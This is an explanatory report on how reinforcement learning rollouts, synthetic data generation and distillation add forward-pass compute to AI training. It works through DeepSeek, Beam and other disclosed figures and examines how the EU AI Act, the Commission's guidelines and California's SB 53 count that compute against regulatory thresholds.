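# Counting reinforcement learning rollouts, synthetic data and distillation as AI training compute

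## What are rollouts, synthetic data and distillation?

Developers train modern language models partly on text that language models wrote, and they obtain this text in three main ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, called rollouts, and the developer adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Synthetic data is text that a model writes for a training collection, which developers usually filter and store before use. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. All three begin with chips running a model to produce output, as they do when a chatbot answers a customer.

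That overlap makes it hard to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Rules on AI development tend to measure training compute and to treat inference, or running a finished model, as a separate activity. When a model generates text for itself or another model to learn from, the process looks like inference but its purpose is training.

### Weights, forward passes and backward passes

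A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, has 671 billion weights, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, chips combine the tokens with the weights, layer by layer, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. This takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication) per active weight per token. In many current models, only some of the weights are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion, so its forward pass takes roughly 74 billion FLOP per token.

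A backward pass happens only in training. The chips compare the model's prediction with the actual next token, then work back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so learning from a token takes about three times as much as reading or producing one. An optimizer step then uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly.

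Pre-training, the stage that gives a model its general command of language, repeats this cycle over a fixed collection of text. Because the whole text exists in advance, the chips can process all its positions in parallel. Each group of chips works on its own share of the text, so the groups must combine their gradients before every optimizer step, which uses the network between them heavily.

Serving a user involves much less than training. The chips run a forward pass over the user's prompt and pick the next token, then run another pass for each token after that until the answer is complete. Engineers call the first part prefill and the second decoding. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes in a row. The chips keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the key–value cache), so each pass processes only the newest token. They don't compute gradients or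 update the weights.

### Reinforcement learning, one batch at a time

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 using only reinforcement learning, and published enough of the settings for a reader to follow one batch through the system. It used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, calls GRPO the open-source standard.

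A round begins with 512 questions in subjects such as mathematics or coding. Software distributes them across inference engines, each with a copy of the current weights. The engines generate 16 answers to every question, or 8,192 in total. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 late in the training run.

DeepSeek then scored R1-Zero's answers using rules, with no judging model. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and added a score for correct formatting. DeepSeek also ran a forward pass of a reference model, an older copy of the weights, over the answers, because the update step penalises too much drift from that copy.

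GRPO turns the scores into a learning signal by comparing answers to the same question. Each answer receives an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its own score and the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 answers in its group. Suppose four answers are right and score 1 while twelve are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate: it yields no learning signal although the chips have spent its full generation budget. The comparison also explains why developers generate so many answers. Chen and colleagues give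 8 or 16 per question as usual, and 64 for a hard task such as writing low-level GPU code, while Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, report that the number can run into the hundreds.

The next step is the first that needs a backward pass. DeepSeek split the 8,192 answers at random into 16 portions, ran forward and backward passes over each, and updated the weights after each portion to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. It then loaded the new weights into the inference engines, a step called a weight refresh, and began the next round. The run made 10,400 updates in about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, or 650 rounds of roughly 18 minutes, so DeepSeek typically trained on an answer some minutes after generating it.

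The chips that generate the answers are called the generator, and the chips that compute the updates are called the trainer. In DeepSeek's run, the same chips did both jobs in alternating phases. After each phase, the software moved that phase's model out of chip memory to make room for the next. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) recommends similar time-sharing for smaller teams, which may lack the hardware for two separate sets of chips.

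Many other recent systems keep two pools. The small setup in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has 8 GPUs for training and 16 for generating, with fresh weights streaming across after every optimizer step. At the large end, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a configured capacity of up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, and more than 80 million rollout executions over twelve production jobs. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a split that stays fixed for the whole run. Under such an arrangement the generator's chips compute forward passes and nothing else from the first day to the last. (How much of the total computation falls to them is the subject of the next section.)

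Using separate GPU pools for generation and training reduces idle time. When the two steps take turns, most GPUs sit idle until the slowest answer in the batch is finished, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains when describing its own design. With separate pools, the generator can keep writing answers while the trainer processes finished ones. In Miles, the generation engines pause only to install new weights.

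The drawback is that some answers come from slightly outdated weights. Learning is on-policy when answers come from the current weights, and the more the weights have changed since an answer was generated, the less reliable the update. Developers therefore limit the age of rollouts. The system in *Motif 3* (2026) discards any that are more than one optimizer step old. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sets the cap at ten steps, a limit its developers never reached in practice, and two of the test runs by Chen and colleagues allowed 16.

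These limits keep the wait short, though long tasks can stretch it. In one coding run that Chen and colleagues describe, a slow attempt took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. Some rollouts never reach the trainer. In another of their runs, the generator started more attempts than the trainer needed, by design, and discarded 60% of them. The discarded attempts also used forward passes but did not update the model's weights.

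### Synthetic data

This kind of reinforcement learning depends on new attempts by the model being trained, but any model can generate synthetic data.

To make its next model, R1, DeepSeek first ran a stage of reinforcement learning, then gave the partly trained model a large set of reasoning prompts and sampled several responses to each. It kept only the correct responses and removed any that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 samples. It added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation, partly from an older dataset. The combined 804,745 samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek then trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on this dataset, making two or three passes through it.

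The chips that generated the samples ran only forward passes, and the backward passes came later in a separate job. Most of the samples came from a descendant of the model trained on them, which GRPO would not allow but ordinary training on text does. For an earlier, much smaller dataset, DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate the reasoning and DeepSeek-V3 to make it readable. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that produced test cases for the coding questions, so its forward passes contributed to scoring even if none of its output entered the training text.

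Developers can choose how long to keep a stored corpus of generated text before training on it. GRPO compares the probability that the generating weights gave each token with its probability under the weights being trained, so old answers become less useful. Training on a stored corpus doesn't require this comparison, so the text can be kept for months, moved to another data centre and used to train several models. The chips that generated the text never need to be connected to the chips that train on it.

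### Distillation

Distillation can follow the same procedure, except that the model generating the data is by definition not the one being trained. DeepSeek used its roughly 800,000 samples to train six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The teacher, which generated the samples, had finished its forward passes before the students' training began, and its weights did not change. Training the students took ordinary forward and backward passes.

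The same samples were synthetic data when DeepSeek used them to train DeepSeek-V3's base model and distillation data when it used them to train Qwen and Llama models. The label for the forward passes that generated them depended on which model DeepSeek later trained, so no one could have determined it by measuring the chips during generation.

A teacher can also supply soft labels, which are the probabilities it computes for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A student can learn to match all of these probabilities, whereas plain text gives it only the one token the teacher chose at each position. The teacher does not need to generate text to produce soft labels. It can compute them for an existing text in one forward pass, the way a server processes a long prompt. Soft labels take up far more space than the text they describe, which gives developers a reason to keep only the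 most probable few at each position, or to run teacher and student at the same time so that the teacher's output is stored for only seconds.

A student can outscore its teacher on some tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares a merged student with an "agentic" teacher, which specializes in using tools. The student scored 80.1 and the teacher 77.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but the student scored lower on DeepSWE, another coding test.

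### Why a generator looks like a server

In all three pipelines, chips generate tokens as they would for a paying user, often with the same software. Gholipour and colleagues note that vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines for running language models, handle both rollouts and customer requests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a single inference system, Atlas, that handles customer traffic, automated evaluations and rollouts. *ROSE* (2026) notes that rollout and serving are both inference workloads, for which teams within a company often maintain a shared engine, and proposes that serving GPUs take on rollouts when demand for rollouts rises.

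The generator's network traffic also resembles that of a server for customers. A large model does not fit on one chip, so in both cases the chips of one engine pass intermediate results to each other. Each engine in the Instella setup, for example, spreads its model over eight GPUs. Training differs in that it repeatedly merges gradients across many groups of chips, which the generator does not do because it has no gradients.

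Gholipour and colleagues nevertheless insist that rollout is "not ordinary serving", and they list five differences:

- The trainer holds all the prompts at the start of a round, whereas customers' requests arrive when they arrive.
- What counts is how soon the whole batch is ready, and the speed of any single reply matters little.
- The same tasks come round again, so earlier lengths and scores can guide the scheduling.
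- The weights keep changing, and cached results from the old weights become useless after each refresh.
- The tokens and their probabilities have to agree with what the trainer computes, or the update goes wrong.

Those differences matter to an engineer who wants to make rollouts more efficient, which is the survey's purpose, but they matter less to someone trying to identify the work from outside. The first three concern the order and timing of requests. The last adds bookkeeping, such as the Instella system's record of which parts of the model handled each token, and leaves the decoding itself unchanged. The changing weights are the most promising difference, since new weights have to be sent to the generator, and a later section discusses whether an inspector could see them arrive. Generating a synthetic corpus or distilling from a frozen teacher gives an inspector no such transfer to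 look for, because the generating weights never change.

### Why the rules separate training from inference

Laws with compute thresholds attach duties to a model once its training compute exceeds a fixed number of FLOP. Proposed international agreements would depend even more on the distinction between training and other computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Existing models could stay in use, but their further training would be limited to $10^{23}$ FLOP.

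Training produces new capabilities, and the public benefits from existing models through inference. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use computation as "an available proxy". In their plan, monitoring chips begins with determining whether the chips are running existing AIs or training new ones.

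A generator makes that first step hard. Its chips run a model forward and output tokens, which looks like the permitted activity under the draft's division, but a smaller group of chips elsewhere uses those tokens to train a more capable model. Whether a legal text would count the generator's FLOP depends on its definitions, which a later section examines.

Calling this work "disguised" training means only that it looks like something else at the chip level, and does not imply any intent to deceive. Developers separate generators from trainers to keep expensive GPUs busy, reuse serving software because it is fast, and describe both choices openly in the technical reports above.

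The same difficulty affects chips designed only for inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers inference chips made deliberately poor at training, so that a country owning only such chips could show that it was not doing large training runs. It warns that some of today's inference chips could probably be repurposed for training without much effort, and that future ones would have to be particularly inefficient at it. Even chips that met this standard could still generate rollouts and synthetic data or run the teacher model in distillation, since none of these tasks requires a backward pass.

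## How much of a training pipeline's computation is forward passes?

Generating text for a model to learn from often takes fewer FLOP than the learning does, but it usually takes more chip time, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of each second waiting for data from memory and does only a fraction of the arithmetic it could. When engineers say that rollouts take most of the compute in reinforcement learning, they generally mean chip time, whereas the thresholds in AI rules are set in FLOP.

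The trainer also runs a forward pass before every backward pass, so forward passes make up about a third of the FLOP in ordinary pre-training. These are easy to distinguish from serving customers because a backward pass over the same tokens follows within moments. The shares below therefore cover forward-only work, meaning tokens that a generator, a teacher or a judging model processes without computing any gradient.

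### Counting operations

For a model with N active weights, a forward pass over one token takes about 2N FLOP and a backward pass about 4N, so training on the token takes about 6N. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), which tests a way of training small models with a teacher's help, uses these figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also uses them, multiplied by the number of tokens.

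These figures are approximations that leave out the output layer and attention, the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. Together, the two would add about a third to the total for a model with a billion weights. The omission matters less when comparing generation with training, because it affects both and leaves their ratio at roughly one to three.

Suppose a model generates a token and then trains on it once. Generation costs 2N and training 6N, so generation is 25% of the FLOP. Discarding tokens raises that share. If the developer keeps one token in ten, generating ten costs 20N and training on the survivor costs 6N, which makes generation 20/26 of the total, or 77%. Training repeatedly on the same tokens lowers the share: with three passes over everything, generation falls to 2/20, or 10%. In general, if a developer keeps a fraction $k$ of the generated tokens and trains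 on each of them $e$ times,

$$\text{generation's share of FLOP} = \frac{2}{2 + 6ke}$$

Real pipelines fall across this range. In the coding run Chen and colleagues describe, the generator discarded 60% of its attempts. If those were as long as the attempts it kept, generation would be about 45% of the FLOP. DeepSeek made two or three training passes over the corpus it generated for R1, so generation was only 10 to 14% of the FLOP for the samples it kept. Including the rejected samples would raise that share, depending on how many there were.

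The formula leaves out other models that read the generated text. In R1-Zero's training, a reference model processed every answer, adding 2N per token and raising the forward-only share to 4/10, or 40%. In the last 400 steps of R1's training, DeepSeek also used reward models, which score answers that no program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward model with the same architecture as R1. If a reward model of that size reads the whole answer, it adds another 2N per token and raises the forward-only share to half. Preparing the training data for the helpfulness reward model also took forward passes. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of candidate answers four times, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs after dropping those whose scores were too close.

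Agents can add far more forward-pass computation. A coding agent alternates between issuing commands and reading the results, and Gholipour and colleagues include the repeated processing of this growing context in the cost of a rollout. In an attempt of 50 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, an engine that keeps its intermediate results in memory processes 50,000 tokens in all. An engine that loses them after every turn processes 1.275 million, about 25 times as many, while the trainer still uses the same 50,000. In that case, forward-only work would be nearly 90% of the FLOP even if no tokens were discarded. Well-run systems stay close to 50,000, although every weight refresh forces some reprocessing.

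### Counting chip time

Converting FLOP into chip time requires knowing the chip's utilisation, which is the percentage of its peak arithmetic rate that it achieves. Decoding has low utilisation because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for each new token, which takes much longer than the arithmetic. Servers raise utilisation by batching requests so that they share each fetch, but long answers fill the memory with cached results, which limits the batch size. In training, the answers are already complete, so the chip can process thousands of tokens per fetch.

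If utilisation is 5% for decoding and 40% for training, generating a token takes 2/0.05 = 40 units of chip time and training on it takes 6/0.40 = 15. Generation is then 73% of the chip time but 25% of the FLOP. These utilisation figures are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from a particular system. The table applies the same assumptions to other cases. It also uses 40% for the reference model, which processes finished text as the trainer does.

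| What happens to the generated tokens | Forward-only share of FLOP | Forward-only share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on three times | 10% | 47% |
| Trained on once | 25% | 73% |
| Trained on once, after a reference model reads them | 40% | 75% |
| One in ten kept, then trained on once | 77% | 96% |

The chip-time column depends on the ratio between the two utilisation figures, and eight to one may be too high. Reflection AI reached 18 to 21% utilisation when pre-training its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. With 20% for training and 5% for decoding, generation's share of chip time falls from the table's 73% to 57%. Generation and training take equal time when the trainer's utilisation is three times the generator's.

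The same ratio also complicates converting GPU-hours to FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared two ways of estimating training compute, one from the model's size and token count and the other from the hardware and its running time. For 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size is tolerable for a threshold set in powers of ten, but the comparison covered training compute, not generation. Someone who applied a trainer's 40% utilization to hours that a generator spent decoding at 5% would overstate the generator's FLOP eightfold. The numerical format also matters, because a chip typically performs twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits.

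R1-Zero's training compute looks very different in FLOP than in chip-hours. Its 650 rounds produced about 5.3 million answers. Answers grew longer during training, and 5,000 tokens is a guess at their average length, close to the 5,355 tokens of the samples DeepSeek later collected for R1. At 10N per token, for the generator, the reference model and the update together, the run comes to about $10^{22}$ FLOP. DeepSeek's 512 chips, each capable of roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, could have done 36 times as much in the 198 hours they were occupied, so overall utilisation would be under 3%.

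DeepSeek reports that the full training of DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero's base model, took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours (quoted in *DeepResearchEval*, 2026). At 40% utilisation, that is about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. R1-Zero's run therefore took 3.6% of the GPU-hours of V3's training, but only about 0.25% of the FLOP. Doubling the guessed answer length would raise the FLOP share to about 0.5%, still far below the GPU-hour share.

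### Measured shares

Gholipour and colleagues timed the phases of a small run that trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 16 Huawei Ascend 910B chips. They ran the phases one after another, so the times for generating, scoring, updating and sending out new weights added up to the full length of a step. Over the first 60 steps, generation took 49% of the average step. When they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning, it took 58%.

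Those shares are probably low for reasoning models. The prompt and answer lengths came from a week of customer traffic on a Microsoft Azure service in October 2024, and replies to customers are shorter than the text a model generates when working through competition mathematics. Gholipour and colleagues make this point and call their measurement a small-scale illustration. The earlier studies they cite found that generation took roughly 70%, 85%, and, where outputs are long, over 90% of step time.

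That 90% share of elapsed time also overestimates the time spent on forward passes, because it includes time chips spend waiting for the slowest answer in a batch.

If the generator and trainer run on separate chips, the sizes of the two pools give each one's share of the hardware. Beam's generator had 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs for each trainer GPU, or about 80 to 84% of the total. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an engineering study of reinforcement learning for coding agents, describes a run with three inference servers and one training server, so 75% of the servers were for inference. The Instella setup used 16 GPUs for generation and 8 for training, which puts the generator's share at 67%.

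Beam's ratio of about 4.5 generator chips per trainer chip is higher than the simple arithmetic suggests. If its trainer had learned once from every generated token, the trainer's utilisation would have been 13 or 14 times the generator's. More likely, some of the difference comes from attempts that never reached the trainer, contexts the generator had to read again, and waiting while an agent's tools ran.

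Software affects the ratio too. The trainer in *FlashNext-RL* is heavily optimised, and *FlashNext-RL* includes an estimate that a trainer without those optimisations would need roughly 7 to 10 times the capacity to keep up, with the same three inference servers. The generator's share of the hardware would fall from 75% to between 22 and 29%, for the same model and the same rollouts. (This is a projection from component tests. Nobody ran the larger trainer.)

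Engineers are also making the generator more efficient, but their techniques do not always reduce both time and FLOP. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. TLT, a system that Gholipour and colleagues list, shortens training by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 this way. However, the large model also does arithmetic on proposals that it then rejects, so the FLOP per accepted token go up. Skipping questions that are too easy or too hard to teach the model anything saves both time and FLOP. GRESO, a method of this kind, halved training time and cut the number of rollouts by a factor of 3.35.

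### AlphaGo Zero

Forward passes can account for most of the FLOP too. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, which learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, running forward passes of its neural network to evaluate the positions it reached, and the result of the search became a training example for the network. Erben and colleagues put the search at about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per move and training on that move at about $10^{11}$, so search took about 99.8% of the FLOP.

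AlphaGo Zero needed about 1,600 forward passes to produce one training example, whereas each token a language model writes can be used for training. To match that ratio, developers training a language model on its own output would have to discard all but one token in about 1,600. Developers who sample many answers to a hard question and keep only the best move somewhat closer to AlphaGo Zero's ratio.

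### When the generator is a larger model

So far the generator and the model in training have been the same size. In distillation the teacher is usually larger, and its FLOP per token grow in proportion to its active weights. A teacher with ten times the student's active weights uses 20N FLOP to generate each token, where N is the student's number of active weights, and the student uses 6N FLOP to train on it. Generating the corpus therefore takes 3.3 times as many FLOP as training the student, if the student makes a single pass over it.

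The teacher takes 96% of the chip time if it writes the text at 5% utilisation. If it reads existing text to produce soft labels at 40% utilisation, it takes 77%, the same as its share of FLOP.

The teacher's share of the compute varied widely across DeepSeek's distilled models. The teacher used about 74 billion FLOP to generate each token. Training the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, took 18 to 27 billion FLOP per token over two or three passes through the data, so the teacher used about three or four times as much as the student. The largest student had 70 billion weights, all of them active, and took 840 to 1,260 billion FLOP per token to train. The teacher added less than a tenth to that, even though it had 671 billion weights in total. All six students learned from the same corpus, and generating it took 3 to 5% of the FLOP used to train all of them, not counting rejected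 samples.

Researchers count the teacher's computation when they want a fair comparison between training methods. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, the models trained without a teacher received 1.42 to 1.44 times as many tokens, to make up for the computation used by the teacher and the method's other additions. The other additions came to less than 10%, so the teacher's forward passes must have added about a third to the student's training computation. A teacher the same size as its student would add exactly a third, 2N operations per token on top of 6N.

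### How large is reinforcement learning beside pre-training?

Until recently, the published answer was that forward passes made up a small share of the computation. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the supervised dataset and 41,000 for R1. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed. It excludes experiments on a smaller model, which used older chips. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 5% of the hours DeepSeek had already used for V3.

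Other post-training methods can use even less computation. Erben and colleagues estimated the computation for the preference training of Tülu 405B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Training on 150 million tokens, plus a reference model's forward pass over them, takes about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Making the original model took about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much. The estimate excludes the forward passes of the other models that wrote and graded the answers. The next section discusses whether a rule should include them.

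*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours of a much smaller project, which adapted a model to Indian languages. Continued pre-training, which trains an existing model further on new text, took about 35,100 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Supervised fine-tuning on examples took another 17,200 hours, and the reinforcement learning run used for the released model took 763.

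Patel and AJ reported in June 2025 that AI labs were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, but expected them to spend billions of dollars on it later. These are industry analysts' claims about companies that do not publish their budgets, so they are weaker evidence than disclosed figures.

Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, about 3.2 million GPU-hours. It then used around 10,500 GPUs of the same type for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, generating over 100 million rollouts. If all those chips were in use throughout, reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, 2.2 times as many as pre-training.

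| Model | Pre-training, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 2,788,000 (all of V3's training) | 142,000 | 5% | Disclosed hours |
| Indic model | 35,100 (continued pre-training only) | 763 | 2% | Disclosed hours |
| Beam | 3,200,000 | up to 7,100,000 | about 220% | Calculated from disclosed chips and days |

Measured in FLOP, Beam's order probably reverses again, with pre-training ahead of reinforcement learning. Pre-training used 23.4 billion active weights and 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the 6N rule. If every rollout token took 2N to generate and 6N to train on, 100 million rollouts would need to average nearly 180,000 tokens each to match that. This is possible, since Beam can handle a million tokens at once, but it would be a high average for a mixture that included mathematics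 and general questions as well as long coding tasks. The required length would be lower if contexts were read more than once. Without a disclosed token count, the FLOP of Beam's reinforcement learning can only be guessed, though its GPU-hours are reasonably well known.

Beam is one model, and Reflection AI believes its run was among the largest by any open-weight developer. There are no comparable figures for the leading closed models. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. They based much of their own guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

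The ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute may become harder to raise as it grows. When reinforcement learning uses 5% as much compute as pre-training, a developer can increase it tenfold and add less than half to the total. At Beam's ratio, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by seven, so it would need to bring large gains to be worthwhile. Reflection AI reports that in its own tests, Beam kept improving as reinforcement learning compute increased, with no sign of a plateau.

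That result does not show how much the extra training improved the model. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model write longer answers (R1-Zero's grew steadily throughout its run), which can raise scores by themselves and take more compute every time someone uses the model. A comparison at a fixed answer length would separate the two effects.

### Synthetic data and spare chips

DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to generate R1's supervised data, a rare disclosed figure for the compute behind generated text. This yielded about 4.3 billion tokens after rejected samples were removed, or 860,000 per GPU-hour. At that rate, a corpus of a trillion tokens, about 4% of the size of Beam's pre-training data, would take 1.2 million GPU-hours, more than 40% of the GPU-hours used for all of V3's training. In FLOP, a model of V3's size would need about $7 \times 10^{22}$ to generate the trillion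 retained tokens, under 2% of V3's training. The extrapolation is rough, since DeepSeek reused some older data, and a newer engine on newer chips would be faster.

A published total could easily omit the compute used to produce corpora on that scale. The Indic model's itemised hours leave out the inference used to translate text for it, along with tests, retries and discarded runs, so readers can't tell from them whether translation took more or less chip time than reinforcement learning.

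Generation can also happen in a different place from training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for a model with 32 billion weights on a worldwide network of contributors that anyone could join. Large companies can use their own spare chips, because they must own enough hardware to serve customers at the busiest hour and some of it is idle the rest of the day. According to Patel and AJ, at least one laboratory uses these idle chips to generate synthetic data for training. The laboratory already needs the chips for customers, so the data is almost free, and the hours spent generating it may not appear in a training budget.

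## Which forward passes do the legal compute thresholds count?

For the largest models, the European Union counts most of the forward passes behind rollouts, synthetic data and distillation. California's law names reinforcement learning but not synthetic data or distillation. A study by outside experts for the European Commission would leave out reusable synthetic text, although the EU's law mentions it. Two developers with the same pipeline could therefore get different totals if they used different definitions.

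### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers, the companies that place a model on the market, when their models pose "systemic risk". These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have capabilities matching those of the most advanced models once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

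The article does not define cumulative computation. Recital 111, part of the preamble that guides how courts and officials read the Act, covers any work meant to improve a model's abilities before its release. Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. Rollouts fit this description because a developer generates them to make the model more capable, though the recital doesn't list them.

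Under the recital, whether a forward pass counts depends on its intended purpose. A pass counts if the developer ran it to produce training text, but not if it ran the same pass to answer a customer's question.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the official reading of these words. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests three weeks later. A summary by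 the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the published text. The later date looks like a slip and is weak evidence of a revision.

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a model trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, the provider should count the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

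Rollouts fit this description closely because a model writes them, the public usually can't see them, and developers select among them. The passes of a reference model or a reward model over the answers are not mentioned, but they seem to count under the broad rule because they help produce the update. A teacher's soft labels seem to count for the same reason.

The Commission also lists computation that a provider may leave out:

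- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that serve only to diagnose the model
- research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data
- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models such as reward models
- recomputing activations, the intermediate results of a forward pass, to save memory

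These exclusions separate making a teacher from running it. The FLOP that trained the teacher don't count towards the student, but the FLOP the teacher spent writing the student's private training text do. (Who reports them when another company runs the teacher is a question for a later section.)

Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps one must count all 100, but may count none if they abandon the whole batch as a failed experiment. The forward passes are the same in both cases, and the developer might not decide whether to keep any samples until weeks after generating them.

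The exemption for public data has a similar effect. The Commission justifies it by saying that published synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is reasonable for text a developer finds on the internet, but less persuasive for text the developer generated itself, because it knows where that text came from. A developer could apparently remove the forward passes that generated a corpus from its own total by publishing the corpus, though this would also make the corpus available to competitors.

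The memory exemption plainly covers the training practice of discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. A generator that drops its cache between an agent's turns also recomputes activations to save memory, but the guidelines don't specify whether these repeated passes count. In the earlier example of a 50-turn attempt, they raised the number of tokens processed about 25-fold.

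### Two thresholds, two ways of counting

The European Commission uses a second, lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative threshold is $10^{23}$ FLOP, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. For this threshold, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. The wider cumulative count applies only when a provider is assessing whether a model poses systemic risk.

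The narrow count can leave out most of a distillation pipeline's compute. Suppose a student with 5 billion active weights trains once on 2 trillion tokens, which takes $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A teacher with ten times as many active weights takes $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to write those tokens. If only the student's updates count, it is below the $10^{23}$ line, while the full pipeline is at 2.6 times the line. On the most natural reading of the guidelines, the teacher's passes don't count, because they fall under the cumulative definition and the student is far below $10^{25}$ FLOP. Rollouts are harder to classify, since they feed an update within minutes and might be said to contribute to it directly.

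According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Most disclosed reinforcement learning runs are far smaller. R1-Zero's, for example, used about 0.25% of V3's training FLOP.

### How precisely must a provider count?

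A provider has to estimate its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, then track the total throughout development. The Commission counts later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. A large reinforcement learning run after release could therefore take a model from below $10^{25}$ to above it. The provider would then have two weeks to notify the Commission.

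The estimate only needs to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. If a provider reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the true figure could be $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ and the report would still meet the standard. In many pipelines the generator's whole contribution is smaller than this margin. A provider must still count the passes it knows about, since it also has to document its assumptions, but an outsider comparing totals would struggle to notice if it left them out.

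The guidelines accept both estimating methods described earlier, based on hardware and on model size, and write the second as $6PD$, for $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. A provider who uses $6PD$ alone will omit the compute used for generation, because $D$ excludes tokens that a model generated and then discarded. Generation would add about $2PD_g$, where $D_g$ is the number of tokens processed in generation. The Commission requires providers to count these forward passes but gives no formula for them.

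### California, New York and the old federal order

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

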